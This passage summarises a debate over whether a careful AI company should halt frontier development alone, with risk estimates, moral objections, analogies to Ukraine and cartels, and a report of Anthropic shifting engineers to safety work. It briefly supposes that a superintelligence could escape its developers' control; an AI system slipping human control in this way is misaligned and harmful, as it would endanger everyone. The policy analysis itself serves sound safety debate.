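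A careful company that stops alone may raise the chance of a general pause, but it may also raise the danger if no pause follows. Alexander's overall estimate of the risk, 25 per cent, can serve as a rough figure for the risk without a pause, with the other numbers kept from the worked example. If stopping raised that figure to 30 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if it also raised the chance of a pause from 10 to about 26 per cent. If stopping raised the risk without a pause to only 26 per cent, raising the chance of a pause to about 14 per cent would be enough.

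Mowshowitz accepted Alexander's strongest point, that people should prepare for the possibility that no pause happens. But he thought this applied more to the world as a whole than to any one person or group, and that a few more resignations could help even with that preparation by raising the alarm. He also rejected Alexander's claim that most people worried about AI wanted only unilateral stopping.

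Alexander and Oliver Habryka also disagreed about whether the fallback would work. Alexander gave a very good version of it at least a 90 per cent chance. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Someone who agrees with Habryka loses little by weakening the fallback.

Buterin objected on moral grounds. He thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's essays. A plan to race ahead because one trusts oneself fails this test, since every competitor can adopt it just as sincerely. He thought Alexander's plan was in practice the same as cruder calls for American dominance.

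Alexander replied that when bargaining fails, people do not usually ask the better side to surrender. He would not ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army, though he thinks war is evil. Pace (2026) quoted this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offered other comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubted that the government should reward the citizens.

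A careful company that builds superintelligence first might still lose control of it and endanger everyone, which a Ukrainian victory would not do. Alexander's comparison to Ukraine therefore works only if he is right that careful developers would probably keep control of it.

Irving thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of unilateral stopping. In the version Irving defended, a leading company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company can lose only a limited part of its lead, which answers much of Alexander's worry. But the pause also puts less pressure on competitors, because they know it will end if they ignore it.

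Anthropic's delay at the end of November had some of these features. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. But Anthropic tied its restart to its own progress on safety, without asking competitors to stop or offering to wait longer if they did. Campaigners could have taken such an offer to OpenAI and Google.
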